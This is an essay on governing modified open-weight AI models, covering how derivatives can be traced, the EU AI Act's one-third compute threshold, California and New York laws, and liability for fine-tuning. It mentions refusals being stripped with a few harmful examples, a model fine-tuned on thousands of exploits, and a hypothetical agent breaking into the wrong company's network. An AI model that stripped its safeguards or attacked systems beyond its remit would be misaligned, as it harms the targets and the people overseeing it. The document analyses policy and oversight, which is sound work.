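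Woodward's objection justifies some obstacles to accessing the most capable models, such as requiring an account and a stated purpose, but not removing thousands of weaker models. These obstacles would also inconvenience defenders, but a security team can set up access in advance, as Boudier recommends doing with the model itself.

### Tool directories, incident reports and downloads

An agent's tools may come from a public directory or a code platform. The directory can record who published a tool, what permissions it requests and how many people install it. A sudden rise in downloads of a tool that connects agents to exploit databases would be worth investigating. But the directory's operator can't normally see which model uses the tool or why, and many security tools have legitimate users. Developers can also bypass directories by writing their own connections.

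Incident reports can help trace a harm back to the model involved. A 2024 Partnership on AI workshop included reporting channels among its 15 measures for open models, but left some details to be explored. For derivatives, a useful report would give the exact model version and checksum, the base model, the scaffold and tools, and where the user obtained them. Without these details, no one could work out which model to test, even from many reports about "an AI agent".

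Victims can rarely supply this information. The November case on Hugging Face is an exception, because the agent's program ran on the machine where it was created and published the agent's secrets. According to ThreatRoundup, these secrets included an API key and showed that the agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A provider can use such a key to find the customer's account and logs. If the agent had used a downloaded model, there would have been no provider with those records.

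Download statistics are easier to collect but harder to interpret. An automated test system may download the same model every night, while a company may download it once and use it to serve a million customers. Changes in a model's download rate are therefore more informative than its total downloads. If a new derivative of a strong hacking model gains thousands of downloads in a week, an auditor should test it soon, even if it hasn't caused any known harm.

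### Modifications that nobody else handles

If someone downloads GLM-5.3, modifies it on their own machine and never uploads the result, the platform records only a single download of the official model, and no fine-tuning service or cloud provider is involved. If they copy the file from a friend, the platform doesn't even record a download. Better filters on Hugging Face wouldn't help, because the modified model is never uploaded. Incident reports may eventually reveal an attack, but they probably won't identify the model.

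Monitoring is less effective against the most capable attackers, who have the skill and hardware to work privately, than against people who depend on others to do the difficult part. Most users of deepfake adapters downloaded a finished product. Large language models take more work and expensive hardware, so people without those resources depend even more on ready-made versions and hosted services. Making these harder to find can reduce the number of people who attempt misuse, though it doesn't make misuse impossible.

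Public activity also gives defenders some warning. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, and by early October someone had marketed a version for attacks. A security team that watches for such uploads can learn which base models people are adapting and which skills they advertise. It can test those skills on its own network before criminals do. The team can't see private versions, but the makers of those versions may well start from the same base models and use the same published methods.

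Governments could use the records to help settle arguments that now rest on scattered examples. Casper and colleagues point out that because open-weight models are difficult to track, it is harder to weigh their harms and benefits or find good places to intervene. Hugging Face could publish a short notice for each serious removal, with the reason, the base model and the number of downloads beforehand. Researchers could then check whether the platform applies its rules consistently, and how many people already had a copy when it acted.

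## Who is legally responsible for assessing a modification

Suppose the testing business's agent breaks into the wrong company's network. EU law probably didn't require the testing business or the security firm to test the agent's hacking ability beforehand, and it is unclear whether the upstream developer's duties extended to what the two firms built. California's law on frontier models probably doesn't cover the two firms either.

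### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or pays someone else to, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning can create a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when whoever fine-tuned it becomes the new model's provider.

The European Commission, which enforces these duties through its AI Office, published its interpretation in July 2025 as *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under the guidelines, a downstream developer becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

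The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines could also cover smaller modifications, because one that greatly improved a model's hacking ability would seem to change its capabilities significantly. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm article, also treats compute as only one possible trigger for becoming a provider. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

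A new provider's duties depend on the original model. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious harm on a large scale.

| Original model | Duties of a modifier who becomes a provider |
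|---|---|
| General-purpose, no systemic risk | Document the modification, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the new training data, and appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere |
| General-purpose, with systemic risk | All of that, plus notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft |

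Free, open-source releases are exempt from the duties to document the model and appoint a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. Even a developer who exceeds the one-third threshold has to test for dangerous capabilities only if the original model was in the systemic-risk class.

### Working out the line

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for becoming a provider is 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute takes 3 × 10²³ operations, about 3% of the threshold. At the price and processor speed assumed earlier, that run would cost about $625,000, while reaching the threshold would cost about $21 million. The attacker OpenAI imagined could therefore spend an entire seven-figure computing budget without becoming a provider.

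If a downstream developer doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original training used, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

| Operations used to train the original | Line if the developer knows this figure | Line if the developer can't know or estimate it | Fine-tuning at 1% |
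|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ (systemic risk) | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ |
| 9 × 10²⁴ (no systemic risk) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² | 9 × 10²² |

The substitute line is lower in both rows. For the smaller model it is 90 times lower, so the 1% run would make someone a provider only if they couldn't work out the original figure. An upstream developer that keeps its training figures secret could therefore create duties for its customers. This shouldn't happen often, because anyone who knows a model's size and roughly how much text it learned from can estimate the figure with the 6NT formula, and the Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%.

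Large gains in capability can take far less compute than the one-third threshold. If the security firm had started from GLM-5, which processed 27 trillion tokens in its first stage of training, it would have needed at least 9 trillion tokens to reach one third. It used 30 million, which is 300,000 times fewer. Toolformer's large gains took about 0.1% of the original compute, and ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

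Some modifications add little or nothing to the compute count. The testing business added a browser and a terminal, which requires no training. A developer who distils skills from a much stronger model doesn't have to count the compute used to train that model. For merged models, the Commission adds the compute used to produce the combined weights to the new model's total, but doesn't specify in its section on modifiers whether that compute also counts towards the one-third threshold.

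The rule also doesn't apply to a provider's own later work. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle. GLM-5.3 would therefore not count as a new model if it came from the same run as GLM-5.2, however much Z.ai spent on the update. But providers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing them throughout that lifecycle.

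### Why the Commission chose compute

The European Commission considered it impossible to list every capability that makes a model general-purpose, and wanted a test that developers could easily apply. Compute is a single number that reflects both model size and the amount of training data. A developer who uses a third of the original compute has probably also used a lot of new data, which is relevant to the copyright and training-data duties. The Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk.

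The threshold is relative to the original model's training compute because a fixed threshold would apply first to people who modify large models. Training on a billion tokens takes ten times as many operations if the model has ten times as many weights. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one third of the original compute. It calls the rule "primarily forward-looking" and may change it.

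These are decent reasons for giving duties to developers above the threshold, but they don't show that developers below it should have none, because upstream developers can't foresee the effects of every small modification either. The better argument for a high threshold is that a low one would burden the makers of many harmless derivatives.

*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) proposes keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured check of what could go wrong. A developer would become a provider if the modification exceeded the threshold or the scan found major risks. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally pass the scan, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might not. The security firm would almost certainly become a provider, because the danger of several thousand worked exploits would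 be obvious in a scan.

This would be a better test for the invented case, and it works for tools and prompts as well as training. But a scan finds only the consequences that someone thinks of. Few developers would have predicted emergent misalignment, which Hacker and Holweg cite as a reason not to assume that small datasets are harmless. Scanning would have to be combined with at least a short test of the finished model.

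The Commission's final text also omits a safeguard that Hacker and Holweg describe from an earlier draft. Under that draft, a modifier would have taken on systemic-risk duties if its modification pushed total training compute, including the original training, past 10²⁵ operations. Suppose the original training took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the modification took 2 × 10²⁴. The draft would have covered the modifier because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the final text does not because the modification is below its threshold of 3 × 10²⁴. The draft rule would have made it harder for companies to avoid duties by splitting the work between them.

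### Who answers for changes below the line

Neither the Act nor the guidelines clearly establish who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for someone else's change. If nobody updates the documentation, it will describe only the original model, and customers could receive a fine-tuned model with different biases and risks.

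Orrick sees a likely exception if the downstream developer markets the model under its own name. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar conclusion by analogy with the Act's rules on high-risk systems. If they are right, putting its own name on a model could give a firm duties that fine-tuning the model on thousands of exploit examples would not. In their example, a firm called Prompt Company becomes the provider of an existing model if it offers the model to its staff as "PromptCompany-GPT", but it could avoid this by calling the model "UnicornGPT".

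The original provider may also have no way to learn about the modification, because the Act doesn't require downstream developers to report one. Orrick therefore advises providers to address modifications in their contracts. A licence can require the customer to report modifications, supply documentation, permit audits and pay for any regulatory fines it causes, and can forbid certain kinds of fine-tuning.

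That works when two companies negotiate a licence, but it works badly for open-weight models, because a provider that restricts modification too much can lose the Act's open-source exemptions. The Commission allows proportionate, safety-related limits on use, but Orrick points out that it hasn't defined which terms qualify. Someone who anonymously removes a model's refusals is also unlikely to comply with a reporting clause.

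Successive modifications can together exceed the compute threshold even if none does alone. For example, if three developers build on one another's work and each uses 20% as much compute as the original training, they use 60% in total. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't specify whether modifications add up over time even when one developer makes them all, and advises developers to keep a running total.

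Legal responsibility may be clearer for closed models. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the European Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the original provider made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor. An original provider that keeps the weights could therefore be responsible for the fine-tuned version as part of its own model. That would be reasonable, since it can see the training data and run the tests.

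The testing business may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system, meaning the finished product rather than the model inside it. The strictest duties apply to high-risk uses. According to Hacker and Holweg, a company that uses a general chatbot to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change the model. An agent for testing network security doesn't obviously belong to a high-risk category. If it doesn't belong to one, the remaining duties mostly concern transparency and staff training.

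### Enforcement since August 2026

The main change in 2026 came on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can now request information, evaluate models itself, and require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

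Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies, and CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. The CADE report also describes newer answers from the AI Office, under which duties can shift depending on how much a model is modified and who controls the resulting system in operation. This suggests that the AI Office is considering more than compute.

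The power to withdraw a model is much weaker when its weights are open. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have more time to comply, until 2 August 2027.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, later fine-tuning and other modifications count towards this total. The model in the EU example, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, is well below California's threshold.

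Counting fine-tuning toward a model's training compute doesn't necessarily make the person who did it responsible. Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained 2026*, a guide from a compliance company, defines a frontier developer as one that trained a frontier model or initiated its training. If a model took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and someone else fine-tunes it with another 10²⁵, the total of 1.05 × 10²⁶ crosses the 10²⁶ threshold, and the downstream developer might count as having trained the model. That is harder to argue for someone who slightly modifies a model already above the threshold.

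Most small firms would be exempt from the main duty, which is to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. It applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Catastrophic risks include a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement.

According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the law excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, such as a scaffold, if the model itself didn't materially contribute. A model that plans and carries out an attack through someone else's terminal would presumably have contributed. The case would be harder if a conventional hacking program carried out nearly all of the attack and the model only wrote the report.

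SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. An earlier version would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators deleted this requirement, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). A separate California law, which covers more modifications, requires developers to publish information about the training data before they release a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, to the public. That information could help an auditor decide what to test, but the law doesn't require any testing.

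California nearly adopted a more direct rule. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Nearly all downstream developers would have fallen below this fixed threshold too, but it would have settled whether a very large modification counted. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as a milder successor to SB 1047.

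The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as models distilled from them for more than $5 million. Covering distilled models would have closed part of the gap that the EU leaves by not counting the teacher model's compute. But the duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so a company that had spent less would have had no duties for a model it distilled. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

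### Three ways to regulate modifications

Governments could place duties on the people who modify models or on the original developers, or they could rely on guidance and existing liability law. Williams and colleagues compare these options for the EU and the UK.

Rules for modifiers would place responsibility on the people who chose the new data and tools. A regulator could require them to test for new dangerous capabilities, add safeguards and report incidents. But there are many modifiers, and some know too little about the base model to assess the result well. The rules could also discourage useful work, especially by small developers, unless regulators can identify the few modifications that create serious risk.

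Upstream developers are fewer than the developers who modify their models, and usually have more money and staff. A regulator could require upstream developers to build in safeguards and restrict some kinds of modification, which would keep regulation focused on the most powerful models. But upstream developers can't anticipate everything, and the regulator would have no direct way to intervene if their measures failed. They might also forbid harmless modifications to protect themselves.

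Voluntary guidance, combined with clearer rules on how tort law (the law of compensation for harm) applies to people who modify models, would burden developers least. But this approach may be too weak to prevent serious harm, because courts normally act only after someone has been harmed.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both upstream and downstream developers. When governments regulate upstream developers, they should include requirements covering the risks from modification. They should also monitor downstream developers and be ready to impose targeted duties on those who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

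That order makes sense because few upstream developers have published tampering evaluations, so requiring them could improve matters quickly without affecting hobbyists. This would not be enough for open-weight models. Their upstream developers lose control at release, which strengthens the case for duties on modifiers but also makes those modifiers hard to find. Among modifiers, regulators would do best to start with companies that sell modified models, because they are easier to find and have a business to protect.

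### The comparison with aircraft

Williams and colleagues include the certification of modified aircraft among their case studies from other industries. An American aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, which confirms that a design meets the safety rules. Another company that wants to make a major change to that design must apply for a supplemental type certificate and show that the modified aircraft still complies. A minor change gets a simpler approval. If a change is so extensive that the regulator would have to re-examine almost the whole design, the aircraft needs a new type certificate.

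Aviation regulators decide whether a change is major by its effect on things like weight, structural strength and reliability, whereas the EU's one-third rule is based on how much work the change took. By the aviation standard, the security firm made a major change, while a clinic that adapted a model to summarise letters probably made a minor one. The modifier can also build on the aircraft's original certification and concentrate on what the change affects, much as an auditor can start from the upstream developer's tests.

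The comparison with aviation has limits. Engineers can often calculate how a heavier engine will affect a wing, but a downstream developer may have to test a modified model to find out whether the change was major. Aviation also has agreed safety standards, while AI developers still set most of their own limits. And although a regulator can ground an aircraft, it has no similar way to stop people from using a model they have downloaded. Aviation's approach would therefore suit companies that sell modified models better than people who share them anonymously.

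A workable version for AI could start with a short screening test that compares the modified model with the original. The developer would pay for a full audit only if the test showed a clear change, or if the training covered a subject such as exploits or virology.

### Liability for fine-tuning

Liability for harm caused by a model is separate from the rules a developer must follow before releasing it, and the Commission's guidelines expressly leave liability to other laws. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and can be liable for defects. They want a single test for whether a modification makes a company both a manufacturer under that directive and a provider under the AI Act.

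Leyi Zhang (2026) argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning reconfigures a model's abilities by changing how it behaves, what risks it poses and which uses it suits. Zhang concludes that the person who controls that change should carry matching responsibility. Existing law tends instead to treat fine-tuning as an ordinary use of the model, as if the customer had simply called on abilities it already had.

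Zhang proposes that liability follow control over the model's capabilities. Developers would owe a duty of care throughout fine-tuning, with separate liability for the data they use. Courts would judge whether a new capability was foreseeable by an objective standard, so a developer couldn't escape liability by claiming not to have thought of it. Developers would also have to disclose risks and keep records. Zhang thinks the EU is already moving in this direction, and that China's rules on generative AI provide a basis for it but don't specify how to assign responsibility to fine-tuners.

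The evidence on fine-tuning only partly supports Zhang's main point. Some training mainly makes a latent skill more reliable or removes a refusal. In those cases, the upstream developer had already released the dangerous skill, but the downstream developer made it easier to use. A court could divide responsibility by comparing the original and modified models on the same exercises. If the original solved 3 and the modified version solved 12, the downstream developer would have trouble arguing that its work was ordinary use.

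The proposal is harder to defend when applied to small developers. A student who shares a poetry adapter should be safe under an objective standard, since no reasonable person would expect it to help with a cyberattack. But the student might have to hire a lawyer to establish that, and could decide not to publish. Researchers who release a model without refusals would face more legal risk, because its misuse is easy to foresee even when its purpose is to help defenders. They would need an exception, perhaps on condition that they control access to the most capable models.

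Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest harms. A firm with $1 million in assets that causes $1 billion in damage can lose at most 0.1% of that amount. Compulsory insurance could help with companies, but not with anonymous uploaders. Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used.

Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance for small and medium-sized firms without reducing their liability. That works for a business that can buy insurance but does little for a volunteer. It would be fairer to ask everyone who publishes a derivative to name the base model and describe the training data, and to require testing only from those who sell the derivative or train a strong model on a dangerous subject.

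Record-keeping is the cheapest part of Zhang's proposal and perhaps the most useful. If the security firm had kept its training file, a checksum of the base model and its test results, the investigator could find out how much the firm's training had added to the agent's hacking ability. A court could then decide whether the firm should have warned the testing business before handing over the model.
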